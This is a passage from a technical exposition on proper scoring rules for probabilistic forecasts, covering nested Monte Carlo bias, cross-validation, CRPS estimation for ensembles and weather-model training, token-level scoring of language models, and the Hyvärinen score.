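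The expected quadratic score, ∫p(y)²dy − 2∫p(y)q(y)dy, can be estimated without nesting even though the rule is non-local. The integral ∫p(y)q(y)dy is the average of p(y | θ) when y comes from Q and θ comes independently from the posterior, so each outcome needs only one parameter draw. The integral ∫p(y)²dy is the same kind of average, with y drawn from P through a second, independent parameter value. Rainforth and colleagues describe the general method, which estimates the square of an average, without bias or nesting, by averaging products of two independent draws. They extend it to any whole-number power, but it does not apply to the logarithmic score because the logarithm is not a power.

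The nesting also disappears if the outcome has only a few possible values. For a river gauge that reads low, medium or high, a program averages the probability of each level over the 4,000 posterior draws, which takes 12,000 evaluations. These three averages are the whole forecast, and the program can compute any expected score from them. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate shrinks as fast as in ordinary Monte Carlo. They apply the idea to the expected information gain, the criterion that Bernardo derived from the logarithmic score. Unless the experiment has finitely many possible results, computing this criterion generally requires nested integration, because the probability of each result is an average over the prior.

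### The bias from taking the logarithm of an average

The logarithm of a Monte Carlo average of densities is biased, even though the average itself is unbiased. Suppose θ has two equally likely values, under which the observed outcome has densities 0.1 and 0.3. The predictive density is 0.2, so the correct penalty is −log 0.2 = 1.609. An estimate from a single draw of θ is 2.303 or 1.204 with equal probability, so its average is 1.753, which is 0.144 too high. With two draws, the estimated density is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the average penalty is 1.681, which is 0.072 too high.

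This happens because the logarithm curves downwards: an underestimate of the density raises the penalty by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Rainforth and colleagues prove that any strictly curved function of an unbiased but noisy estimate gives a biased result. For the logarithmic penalty with M parameter draws, the bias is approximately

Var[p(y | θ)] / (2M p(y)²),

where the variance is taken over the posterior. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives the same rate of 1/M for nested estimates of financial risk.

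The formula implies that the bias is largest for surprising outcomes, where a few parameter values contribute most of the density. In the Heathrow model with 100 draws, it is about 0.00007 at 15°C and 0.03 at 23°C. The upward bias therefore tends to be larger for models that fit badly.

As with other nested estimates, only more inner draws reduce this bias. In theory, the best allocation makes the number of outer draws, N, grow like M², where M is the number of inner draws for each outer draw. Rainforth and colleagues found that a more even split worked better with limited budgets in a test problem that averaged the logarithm of an inner integral. The best N was about the square root of the total number of draws when the total was 1,000, and about the total to the power 0.6 when it was 10 million.

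### Gibbs utility

One way to avoid the nested calculation is to change the quantity. The Gibbs utility, a name that Vehtari and Ojanen take from Watanabe's work on learning theory, averages the logarithm over parameters instead of taking the logarithm of the average. As a penalty it is

−∫∫ log p(y | θ) p(θ | D) q(y) dθ dy.

The Gibbs penalty has no nonlinear function between its two integrals, so one parameter draw per outcome gives an unbiased estimate. In the example with densities of 0.1 and 0.3, the penalty is 1.753, the same as the average of the one-draw estimates. In general, the nested calculation converges to the Gibbs penalty if M stays at 1, and this penalty is never smaller than the expected logarithmic score.

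The Gibbs form can also be easier to work out by hand. For many standard families, including the normal and the Poisson, log p(y | θ) is a simple expression with a known posterior average, while the logarithm of the posterior predictive density is not simple. Vehtari and Ojanen mention a criterion by Corander and Marttinen that uses the Gibbs form for this reason.

The Gibbs utility instead scores each distribution p(y | θ) in a model and averages the results, so it penalises uncertainty about θ even when the combined forecast is right. Suppose the belief distribution for Heathrow is N(15, 4). Model A assumes a day-to-day variance of 2 and has a posterior variance of 2 for the mean, so its forecast is exactly N(15, 4). Model B has no uncertain parameters and forecasts N(15, 6).

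| Model | Forecast | Expected logarithmic score | Gibbs penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N(15, 4) | 2.112 | 2.766 |
| B | N(15, 6) | 2.148 | 2.148 |

The Gibbs criterion selects B even though A's forecast is perfect according to the analyst's beliefs. Vehtari and Ojanen raise the related objection that a user can rank models with the Gibbs utility but can't use it to decide what forecast to issue with the chosen model.

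A cruder shortcut replaces the posterior with a single estimate of θ, known as a plug-in estimate. This removes the inner integral but makes the forecast too narrow. In the Heathrow model, it gives N(15, 4) instead of N(15, 4.8).

### Replacing the outer integral with observed outcomes

The other way to simplify the calculation is to avoid integrating over outcomes. If the analyst doesn't trust any model to describe future data, which Vehtari and Ojanen call the M-open view, there is no reliable Q to integrate over. The analyst can instead use observed outcomes in place of draws from Q. The simplest method is to fit the model to part of the data and average its realised scores on the rest, the hold-out set.

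Leave-one-out cross-validation uses every observation as a hold-out set of one. For the logarithmic score, the estimate is

−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | D₋ᵢ), where p(yᵢ | D₋ᵢ) = ∫p(yᵢ | θ)p(θ | D₋ᵢ)dθ

and D₋ᵢ is the data without observation i. The outer integral has become a sum of n terms, and the parameter integral remains. In the Heathrow example, the model fitted to all five readings gives 18°C a density of 0.071. Fitted to the other four, it forecasts N(14.25, 5) and gives 18°C a density of only 0.044.

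Scoring the model on the data used to fit it gives too favourable a result, and information criteria are meant to correct for this without refitting. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds a correction based on how much the log density of each observation varies over the posterior. All these quantities can be calculated exactly for the Heathrow model.

| Estimate of the expected logarithmic score | Outcomes used | Value |
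|---|---|---|
| Training score | The five readings used in fitting | 2.120 |
| Self-expected score | All outcomes, weighted by the model's own forecast | 2.203 |
| WAIC, variance form | The five readings, with a correction | 2.340 |
| Leave-one-out | Each reading, predicted from the other four | 2.349 |

Watanabe proved that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree in large samples, and here they differ by less than 0.01 with only five readings.

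A related method, the deviance information criterion, corrects the score using an "effective number of parameters". One version estimates this number from the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the density the model gives to all the data. The survey's formula omitted a factor of 2, which Vehtari and Ojanen (2014) restored in *Errata*. A result in Gelman and colleagues shows why the factor is needed. In large samples, the log-likelihood of a model with k parameters is a constant minus half of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, so its variance is k/2. The Heathrow model has one parameter and a log-likelihood variance of exactly ½, so doubling the variance gives the correct value of 1.

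Refitting the model n times can take far longer than scoring it. Splitting the data into about ten groups and leaving out one group at a time reduces the work to ten fits, at the price of training each fit on less data. Importance sampling needs only the original fit. It reweights T draws from the full posterior to imitate the posterior without observation i, which gives

p(yᵢ | D₋ᵢ) ≈ 1 / [(1/T) Σₜ 1/p(yᵢ | θₜ)].

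This is the harmonic mean of the densities, so draws that give yᵢ a low density dominate it. If three draws give densities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the ordinary mean is 0.233 and the harmonic mean is 0.171. If the first density were 0.001 instead, the harmonic mean would fall to 0.003. For a normal model like the Heathrow one, the weights have infinite variance with only two observations. The errata recommend plotting the weights and estimating the sampling efficiency, but warn that neither check can prove that the estimate has converged.

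Using observed outcomes removes the outer integral for every scoring rule, and this is the case in which the usual claim about non-local rules holds. A leave-one-out logarithmic score needs the integral over parameters only at yᵢ. A leave-one-out quadratic score also needs ∫p(x | D₋ᵢ)²dx, an integral over all possible outcomes that must be recomputed for each i because the forecast changes with the observation left out. The CRPS needs an integral over thresholds, though there are shortcuts when the forecast consists of samples.

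Cross-validation has a further weakness when it is used to choose among many models. Each estimate contains chance error, and the model with the lowest estimate is likely to be one whose error made it look better than it is. If 20 equally good models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.09 too low on average. Vehtari and Ojanen call this selection-induced bias. To compare two models, they recommend using the differences between the models' scores on the same observations, because the spread of these differences indicates how uncertain the comparison is.

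### Keeping the outer integral

Reference predictive methods retain the integral over outcomes and take Q from a rich model, such as an average over all the candidates weighted by their posterior probabilities. If there are explanatory variables, such as a patient's age, the analyst can compute the integral at each observed value and average the results:

−(1/n) Σᵢ ∫ log p(y | xᵢ, D) q(y | xᵢ, D)dy.

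The method compares the candidates with the reference model instead of using the data again, so selection does not add to overfitting. Vehtari and Ojanen point out that if the reference model is overfitted, the method will favour overfitted candidates.

Self-predictive methods evaluate each model under its own forecast, using S(P, P). This can badly mislead model selection because it rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. A model that forecasts N(15, 0.01) for Heathrow has a self-expected logarithmic score of −0.88, far better than the original model's 2.203, but its average penalty on the five readings is about 199. Vehtari and Ojanen observe that a model with zero predictive variance would always be selected under this method.

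Estimates that keep the outer integral vary less from one dataset to another than cross-validation and WAIC do, because they do not rely on a small number of observed outcomes. But their bias depends on how accurate Q is, which the analyst does not know. Cross-validation and WAIC are nearly unbiased for a single model, and the survey recommends them for estimating how well a Bayesian model will predict.

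### A forecast made of 1,000 normals

A common way to approximate the posterior predictive distribution is to keep a set of posterior draws and average their predictive densities. With m draws of a normal model's mean and standard deviation, the forecast is a mixture of m normal distributions:

p(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ N(x; μᵢ, σᵢ²),

where N(x; μ, σ²) is the normal density at x. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, call this the mixture-of-parameters method and report that m is typically in the thousands or tens of thousands.

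With 1,000 draws, the logarithmic score at one outcome takes 1,000 density values, which the program averages before taking the logarithm. The quadratic score needs the same 1,000 values for p(y), plus

∫p(x)²dx = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ N(μᵢ − μⱼ; 0, σᵢ² + σⱼ²).

Each term is the integral of the product of two normal densities. It has this exact formula because it equals the density at zero of the difference between two independent variables with those densities. The pairs (i, j) and (j, i) give the same value, so only 500,500 of the million terms need to be computed, 499,500 for pairs of different draws and 1,000 for draws paired with themselves.

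For example, a mixture of N(14, 4) and N(16, 4) in equal parts gives

∫p(x)²dx = ½ × 0.1410 + ½ × 0.1098 = 0.1254.

If the temperature is 15°C, the density is 0.176, so the logarithmic score is 1.737 and the quadratic score is 0.1254 − 0.3521 = −0.227.

The non-local rule therefore takes about 500 times as much work for realised scores. If the forecast changes every day for a year, the logarithmic score needs 365,000 density values, and the quadratic score needs those plus 183 million pairs.

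The comparison changes for self-expected scores. The self-expected quadratic score is −∫p(x)²dx, which the sum over pairs gives exactly. The self-expected logarithmic score is −∫p(x) log p(x)dx, where the logarithm applies to a sum of 1,000 normal densities. This integral has no closed form, so a program must approximate it. For the two-part mixture above, the sum gives a quadratic score of −0.1254 to four decimal places, while the logarithmic score, about 2.22, requires numerical integration.

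A closed form doesn't always require the least computation. On a grid of 200 temperatures, evaluating the mixture takes 200,000 density values, fewer than the 500,500 pairs in the closed form, and the same values give both self-expected scores to good accuracy. The closed form becomes more useful as the number of variables grows. For three temperatures forecast jointly, a grid with 100 points for each has a million points and needs a billion density values. The closed form still has 500,500 terms, although each one involves a 3 × 3 matrix.

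These calculations treat the mixture as the forecast. If the mixture only approximates the posterior predictive distribution, both scores are biased. The bias in the quadratic score comes entirely from pairing draws with themselves. If the draws are independent, omitting those 1,000 terms and dividing by the number of remaining pairs removes the bias, which is only about 0.00001 in the Heathrow model with 1,000 draws. The logarithmic score has no equally simple correction.

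Krüger and colleagues studied how such approximations converge as m grows. They proved that the mixture's expected CRPS approaches that of the true predictive distribution if that distribution has a finite mean. For the logarithmic score, their proof also requires the outcomes to lie in a bounded interval and the densities to be continuous, with the predictive density positive throughout. In their simulations, numerical integration worked well for the CRPS, but for the logarithmic score they had to cut off the parts of the tails where the logarithms of the densities were no longer finite.

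They also counted operations. The exact CRPS of a mixture requires a sum over pairs, so the number of operations grows like m², while for the logarithmic score it grows like m. They suggest numerical integration as a faster alternative for the CRPS. Using fewer draws also reduces the computation. In their simulations, a mixture based on 150 draws had a lower median CRPS divergence from the true distribution than a smoothed histogram of 20,000 simulated outcomes, and 50 draws were enough under the logarithmic score. With 150 draws, the sum over pairs has 11,325 terms.

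## Forecasts given as samples, and outcome sets too large to sum over

The counts so far assume that a program can compute p(x) or F(x), but a weather ensemble provides only a list of samples. A forecasting centre runs its model many times, with small differences in the starting conditions and in the model itself, and each run, called a member, gives one temperature for Heathrow. The logarithmic score then needs an estimate of the density, while the CRPS and the energy score need only averages over the samples. A language model, by contrast, can compute the probability of any sequence of words, but there are far too many sequences to sum over.

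### Estimating the CRPS from draws

The distance form of the CRPS, E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, contains two averages over the forecast. With m draws x₁, …, xₘ, we can replace each of them by an average over the draws:

(1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Suppose three members give 13, 15 and 18°C, and the temperature turns out to be 16°C. The distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 2, with a mean of 2. The distances between members are 2, 5 and 3. The double sum counts each of these twice and pairs each member with itself at distance zero, so it equals 20, and dividing by 2 × 9 gives 1.111. The score is 2 − 1.111 = 0.889.

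This is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each of the three temperatures a probability of one third. Its F rises in steps of one third at 13, 15 and 18°C. The squared gap is 1/9 from 13 to 15°C, 4/9 from 15 to 16°C and 1/9 from 16 to 18°C, so the total area is again 0.889.

With 1,000 draws there are 499,500 distinct pairs, but a program can avoid listing them by sorting the draws first. The gap between the i-th and the next draw lies inside i(m − i) of the pairs. In the example, the gap of 2°C and the gap of 3°C each lie inside two pairs, which gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 10, the same as 2 + 5 + 3. Krüger and colleagues give a formula that includes the outcome as well. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest draw, the score is

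(2/m²) Σᵢ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)(m·1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½).

The terms for the three members are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 4, and 4 × 2/9 = 0.889. Sorting m draws takes about m log m comparisons, or roughly 10,000 for 1,000 draws. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes a machine-learned weather model, computes its ensemble scores this way.

The energy score has the same sample formula with straight-line distances, but points in a plane have no order to sort by, so the number of distances grows like m². The score also depends on how the components vary together. Suppose two-member ensembles forecast temperatures in °C at two stations. Ensemble A has members (13, 13) and (17, 17), and ensemble B has (13, 17) and (17, 13). If both stations record 13°C, each ensemble has a CRPS of 1 at each station. The energy score is 1.41 for A and 2.59 for B, because only A has a member with 13°C at both stations.

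### Density estimates for the logarithmic score

A staircase distribution function has no density, so the logarithmic score cannot be computed directly from the draws. The usual remedy is a kernel density estimate, which centres a normal curve on each draw and averages the curves. The user must choose the standard deviation of these curves, known as the bandwidth. A common rule sets it to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the draws, divided by the fifth root of m. For the three members, this gives a bandwidth of 2.14°C.

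| Outcome | Logarithmic, bandwidth 2.14°C | Logarithmic, bandwidth 0.5°C | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16°C | 2.13 | 3.32 | 0.89 |
| 25°C | 8.12 | 99.3 | 8.56 |

Both logarithmic columns use the same three members. An outcome of 25°C lies beyond all of them, so its penalty depends almost entirely on how fast the tail of the normal curve centred at 18°C falls, which the bandwidth controls.

Krüger and colleagues studied this problem for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard way to draw parameters from a Bayesian posterior. Each draw depends on the one before. They compared the mixture-of-parameters method with three methods that use only simulated outcomes: the staircase, a kernel density estimate, and a single normal distribution with the draws' mean and variance. The number of operations needed to compute one exact score grows with m as follows.

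| Approximation | CRPS | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of parameters | m² | m |
| Staircase | m log m | Not available |
| Kernel density estimate | m² | m |
| Single normal, once its mean and variance are known | Constant | Constant |

An approximation is consistent under a scoring rule if its divergence from the true predictive distribution shrinks to zero as the number of draws m grows. The staircase is consistent under the CRPS whenever the true distribution has a finite mean, even though the draws are dependent. For the kernel density estimate under the logarithmic score, the paper's proof requires a bounded range of outcomes, plus conditions on the bandwidth and the dependence between draws that are hard to check in practice. The single normal is inconsistent under both rules unless the true distribution is normal.

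Their simulation used a known true distribution, a Student t with 14 degrees of freedom, which has somewhat heavier tails than a normal. They generated 1,000 sets of correlated draws from it and measured each method's divergence. The mixture of parameters did best by a wide margin. Under the logarithmic score, the kernel density estimate varied greatly from run to run, even with large samples. Under the CRPS, it was steadier and did about as well as the staircase.

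They then forecast the growth of the US economy one quarter ahead for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014, using 16 separate chains with 40,000 draws each. A good method should give nearly the same average score whichever chain supplies the draws. Scores for the mixture of parameters varied least between chains under both rules, and under the CRPS the staircase's scores varied less than the kernel density estimate's. Krüger and colleagues recommend the mixture where the model gives a formula for the outcome's distribution at each parameter value, and the staircase with the CRPS where it does not, as with a weather ensemble.

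Although the single normal is inconsistent, its logarithmic score ranks forecasts exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score of the draws does, and that score is proper, though not strictly proper.

### Two sets of draws in leave-one-out CRPS

The R package loo, which computes leave-one-out scores for Bayesian models, requires two sets of predictive draws to compute a CRPS. The package manual, *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models* (Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues, 2026), explains that the formula contains the average distance between two draws from the same distribution. The package takes the distance between the first draw in one set and the first in the other, then does the same for each later pair. This requires S distances for S draws, whereas using all pairs would require about S²/2.

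The two sets must be independent, but calling the same prediction function twice does not guarantee this. Both calls typically use the same parameter values in the same order, so the tenth draw in each set comes from the same θ. When LeeviLindgren (2022) proposed the code on GitHub in *CRPS and SCRPS*, another developer, Yuling Yao, pointed out that such pairs are too close together. The draws in each pair differ only through the randomness of the outcome, while the CRPS must also account for uncertainty about θ.

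Suppose the posterior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and outcomes are normal around θ with standard deviation 1. Two draws that share a θ are 1.13 apart on average, while two independent draws are 2.52 apart. If the outcome is 1, the correct CRPS is 0.70, but using pairs that share a θ gives 1.40. The error is small when the data almost determine θ. In LeeviLindgren's test on 100 simulated regressions, each fitted to 100 data points, it was about 0.006. The package now shuffles the second set before subtracting, and can average over several shuffles to reduce the noise.

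Leaving out an observation adds importance weights. As with the leave-one-out density, draw s gets a weight r_s proportional to 1/p(y | θ_s), where y is the observation left out. The score becomes

Σ r_s |x_s − y| − ½ Σ Σ r_s r_t |x_s − x_t|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs s and t. A pair's weight is the product of two weights, which varies more than either does alone. If one parameter value has 10 times the typical weight, a pair of such values has 100 times the typical weight. The code of an earlier release, *Continuously ranked probability score*, therefore smooths the extreme weights a second time for the pairs. The logarithmic score needs no weights for pairs.

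Nothing in the mathematics requires two sets, since one set already contains independent pairs if its draws are independent. bnicenboim (2023), in *loo_compare for crps and loo_crps*, asked why the package could not split one set in half, and found almost the same estimate that way. Aki Vehtari replied that the halves would have different importance weights and half as many draws, which could matter when the weights vary a lot. Sorting offers another way out, because

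½E|X − X′| = 2E[X F(X)] − E[X],

and a program can estimate the right-hand side from one sorted set. For the three members, it replaces F by 0, ½ and 1, which gives 2 × 8.5 − 15.33 = 1.67. In a GitHub post, *New functions for better support for different scores and metrics*, Vehtari writes that the developers have discussed switching to this form. The July 2026 manual still asks for two sets.

### Correcting for a small ensemble

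Half the mean distance between members was 1.67 in the last calculation but 1.11 in the first. They differ because the first calculation also pairs each member with itself, as in the quadratic score of a mixture. Dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m² leaves those pairs out, and the resulting score is called the fair CRPS. For the three members it is 2 − 1.667 = 0.333.

The right version depends on what the forecast is. If the forecast assigns probability one third to each of 13, 15 and 18°C, its CRPS is 0.889 and needs no correction. If the members are independent draws from a distribution P and the aim is to score P, the uncorrected version is too high on average by S(P, P)/m.

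The bias matters when ensembles differ in size. For the Heathrow forecast of 15°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, S(P, P) is 1.128. If outcomes follow that forecast, an ensemble of 10 draws from it has an average uncorrected score of 1.241. An ensemble of 50 draws from a forecast whose mean is wrong by half a degree averages 1.186, so the worse forecast gets the better score. The fair CRPS ranks them correctly, with averages of 1.128 and 1.163. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), a study of machine-learned weather ensembles, uses the fair version for this reason, since its main ensemble has 51 members and some of its checks use 18.

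Krüger and colleagues see less need for the correction with Markov chain output. With 5,000 draws, the bias in the Heathrow example would be about 0.0002. The correction also assumes independent draws, which a Markov chain does not produce.

The fair CRPS can favour ensembles that are too wide if their members are not independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) states that the score is unbiased when the members are independent draws from one distribution. But a method might, for example, always place two members at equal distances above and below 15°C. With two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, so moving them further apart always improves the expected score, however wide the ensemble already is.

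### Weather models trained with the CRPS

The same bias is more harmful in training, where a program adjusts a model to minimise the score. The uncorrected version rewards spread too little, so it favours ensembles that are too narrow. Suppose outcomes are normal, and a model produces independent normal draws with the right mean and an adjustable standard deviation. The table gives the standard deviation that minimises the expected score, as a fraction of the correct value. The "almost fair" column uses a compromise explained below.

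| Members per training case | Uncorrected | Almost fair | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |

Large weather models train with very few members because each member requires a separate run of the network. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The lower-resolution version has 40,320 grid points and was trained with 4 members for about 4 days on 64 graphics processors. The higher-resolution version has 542,080 grid points and was trained with only 2 members, to limit the computing resources needed, for about 7 days on 128 processors. Four members form only six pairs at each grid point, so computing the score is a minor part of the computation.

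The model generates each member of a forecast from the same starting weather and a fresh sample of random noise. Training compares the members with the actual weather six hours later, and later stages extend this to 72 hours. The forecast density has no formula, so the logarithmic score cannot be computed, but the CRPS can be computed from the members alone. After training, ECMWF can produce as many members as it has computing time for.

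Earlier machine-learned models minimised squared error, which encourages blurred forecasts. A model that forecasts a storm in the wrong place is penalised both there and where the storm occurred, so predicting a weak storm everywhere is safer. Lang and colleagues found that the members of AIFS-CRPS kept realistic small-scale detail over ten days, while a version trained on squared error lost it. For forecasts of up to about two weeks, AIFS-CRPS beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times.

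Lang and colleagues did not use the fair CRPS alone, because it fails to penalize a stray member when all the others are exactly right. Suppose the outcome is 16°C, three of four members are at 16°C, and the fourth is at 36°C. The mean distance to the outcome is 20/4 = 5, and half the mean distance between members is also 5, so the fair score is zero, as if all four members were right. It would still be zero with the fourth member at 60°C. Exact ties are rare in principle, but training programs save time by rounding numbers to 16 bits or fewer, which makes ties more likely. The almost fair CRPS that Lang and colleagues used instead mixes 95% of the fair score with 5% of the uncorrected one. The uncorrected score in this example is 1.25, so the almost fair score is 0.0625, which is enough for training to move the stray member back toward the outcome.

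Rounding also causes trouble when a program subtracts two large, nearly equal averages. Lang and colleagues therefore rearranged the score as a sum over pairs of members of

|xⱼ − y| + |xₖ − y| − (1 − ε)|xⱼ − xₖ|,

where ε is 0.05/m. No term can be negative, since going from one member to the other by way of the outcome is never shorter than going directly.

Later models use the CRPS in similar ways. *Swift* (2025) generates a forecast from noise in one step. Its basic training objective does not make the ensemble's spread realistic, so it uses the fair CRPS to do that. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) gives speed as an advantage of CRPS-trained ensembles over other generative models, because each member takes a single pass through the network. *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction* (2025) instead reports training with the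 uncorrected CRPS formula, which the table above suggests is harmless only for large ensembles.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares FGN, a CRPS-trained model from Google DeepMind, with the company's earlier GenCast, which builds each forecast by removing noise in many steps. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. A model trained on the CRPS has an advantage when tested on it, but FGN's ensemble mean also had a lower squared error in every combination.

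The "marginals" in the title are forecasts of single variables at single places. Training scores of this kind are usually averaged over the map. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) likewise scores each point separately and then combines the results with spatial weights. Such an average cannot distinguish ensembles A and B in the two-station example. If the members show realistic patterns across a region, those patterns must come from the design of the network, since they do not improve the score.

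### Scoring text one token at a time

Language models generate text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. The model gives the probability of any one sequence as a product of 20 conditional probabilities, each for a token given the ones before it, so the logarithmic score is a sum of 20 logarithms. The quadratic score of the whole sequence also needs the sum of squared probabilities over all 10⁹⁰ sequences. That sum equals the average probability of a sequence drawn from the model, so it could be estimated by sampling. But those probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, and a few rare draws would dominate the estimate.

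*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the sum over all possible texts by scoring each token separately. It applies the Brier or spherical score to the model's forecast for the next token, which has 32,000 possible outcomes, and adds up the scores across positions. For 20 tokens this takes 640,000 probabilities. The model would compute all of them even for the logarithmic score, because it produces unscaled weights and must divide each by their total.

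The sum is still strictly proper. To get its expected value, average S(P, Q) over the possible beginnings of the text at each position, then add the averages, where P is the model's forecast for the next token and Q is the true distribution. Each term is smallest only when P equals Q. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its conditional probabilities, so a model that has every conditional distribution right also has the probability of every sequence right.

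Scoring by token or by sequence gives the same number for the logarithmic score, but not for other rules. The token-level version of a non-local rule is only partly non-local, because it uses the probabilities of other possible next words but ignores what the model would have predicted after a different beginning. Suppose a two-word text begins with "rain" or "snow" and ends with "today" or "tonight", and the actual text is "rain today". Two models give every word a probability of one half, except that after "snow" the second model is certain of "today". Under the token-level quadratic score, both models have a penalty of −1, because the actual text does not begin with "snow". Under the quadratic score for whole sequences, the first has a penalty of −0.25 and the second −0.125.

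On two translation tasks and one summarisation task, models trained from scratch with the logarithmic score improved fastest and finished best. The non-local rules did worse, with the spherical score second and the Brier score last. Shao and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score gives a stronger signal early in training, and that it also benefited from settings taken from earlier work tuned for it. A simple calculation supports the first reason. An untrained model gives the correct token a probability of about 1/32,000. The slope of the logarithmic penalty with respect to the model's raw output for that token is then about −1, while the slope of the Brier penalty is about −0.00006, so the Brier score hardly changes the model.

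Training with the logarithmic score first and switching later gave better results. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The first two rows are for translation models switched to the new rule for the last part of training, with the total number of steps unchanged. The other two are for LLaMA language models trained with each rule only during the instruction-following stage, and their scores are averages over four translation directions.

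| Model | Logarithmic throughout | Brier at the end | Spherical at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| English to French | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

On open-ended questions, the LLaMA models trained with the non-local rules did better overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information, while the version trained with the logarithmic rule was better at writing and role play.

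BLEU measures translation quality, not the accuracy of probabilities, so these gains do not show that the non-local rules produced better forecasts. During the switch on the English–German task, BLEU and the Brier and spherical scores improved, but the logarithmic score became much worse. All three rules have the same optimum, but a model that cannot reach it may have to score worse under one rule to score better under another.

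Translation models are often trained towards a slightly smoothed target, which reserves a little probability for every token to prevent overconfidence. The Brier and spherical scores barely penalise a model that gives the other tokens no probability. In an example with 100 tokens and 10% smoothing, the expected spherical reward is 0.9011 for the smoothed forecast and 0.9010 for a forecast that gives one token all the probability, while the second forecast's expected logarithmic penalty is infinite. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues therefore added back a logarithmic term for tokens whose probability falls below the smoothed minimum. On ten small translation tasks, the average BLEU was 33.91 before the switch, 33.80 with the smoothed Brier score alone, and 34.49 with the extra term.

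Later work extends the token-by-token approach to models with continuous outputs. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score for the identity of each token to models that generate text through continuous vectors. It also describes EAR, a 2025 image model by Shao and colleagues that generates a picture one continuous piece at a time. These pieces have no convenient density, so EAR's training uses an energy score estimated from samples.

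## Rules that use the slope and curvature of the density

Many models specify a density only up to a constant. They give each outcome x a weight w(x), and the density is p(x) = w(x)/Z, where Z = ∫w(x)dx is the normalising constant. The logarithmic score is then log Z − log w(y), so evaluating it requires Z, as with unscaled weights for categories. Computing Z is usually impractical for an outcome with hundreds of components, such as the pixels of an image. A rule can avoid Z by using derivatives of the density at y.

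Parry and colleagues call a rule local of order m if

S(P, y) = s(y, p(y), p′(y), …, p⁽ᵐ⁾(y)),

where p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the m-th derivative of the density. Strictly local rules have order 0, and by Bernardo's theorem only the logarithmic score is proper among them. Higher orders allow more rules, which still need no integral over other outcomes.

### The Hyvärinen score

Hyvärinen proposed the best-known rule of order 2 in 2005, as a way to fit models whose normalising constant is unknown. As a penalty it is

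S(P, y) = p″(y)/p(y) − ½(p′(y)/p(y))².

If u = p′/p is the slope of log p, the score equals u′(y) + ½u(y)², the curvature of the log density plus half its squared slope. Some papers double the score, which does not change any ranking.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope is −(y − μ)/σ² and the curvature is −1/σ², so

S(P, y) = (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ².

If the temperature at Heathrow is 17°C, the forecast with mean 15°C and standard deviation 2°C has a Hyvärinen score of 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, and the forecast with mean 17°C and standard deviation 3.3°C has a score of −0.092. The first forecast does better because its score is lower. In the earlier comparison, the two forecasts tied under the logarithmic score, and the second did better under the three non-local rules.

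The squared slope alone would reward flat forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the first forecast but reports a standard deviation of 4°C. The expected value of ½u² falls from 0.125 to 0.008, but the curvature term rises from −0.25 to −0.0625, so the total worsens from −0.125 to −0.055.

Multiplying the density p by a constant c also multiplies p′ and p″ by c, so c cancels in the ratios p′/p and p″/p. A program can therefore compute the score from the weights w(x) without Z. The spherical score doesn't require Z either, because c cancels between p(y) and √(∫p(x)²dx), but it requires a different integral over outcomes, ∫w(x)²dx.

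### Fitting a model without its normalising constant

Parry and colleagues illustrate the saving with an exponential family, a set of densities of the form

p(x) = exp(a(x) + θx)/Z(θ),

where a is a known function and θ is the parameter to estimate. The slope of log p is a′(x) + θ and its curvature is a″(x), so the Hyvärinen score is a″(x) + ½(a′(x) + θ)². The average score over n observations is smallest when the average of a′(xᵢ) + θ is zero, which gives

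θ̂ = −(1/n) Σ a′(xᵢ).

Maximum likelihood, which minimises the average logarithmic score, requires the derivative of log Z(θ) instead.

In their application, a quantity follows a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, but a value x enters the data only with probability k(x). The density of the recorded values has ∫k(x)exp(−(x − θ)²/2)dx in its denominator, and this integral usually has no simple formula. The estimate needs only the slope of log k:

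θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [xᵢ − (log k)′(xᵢ)].

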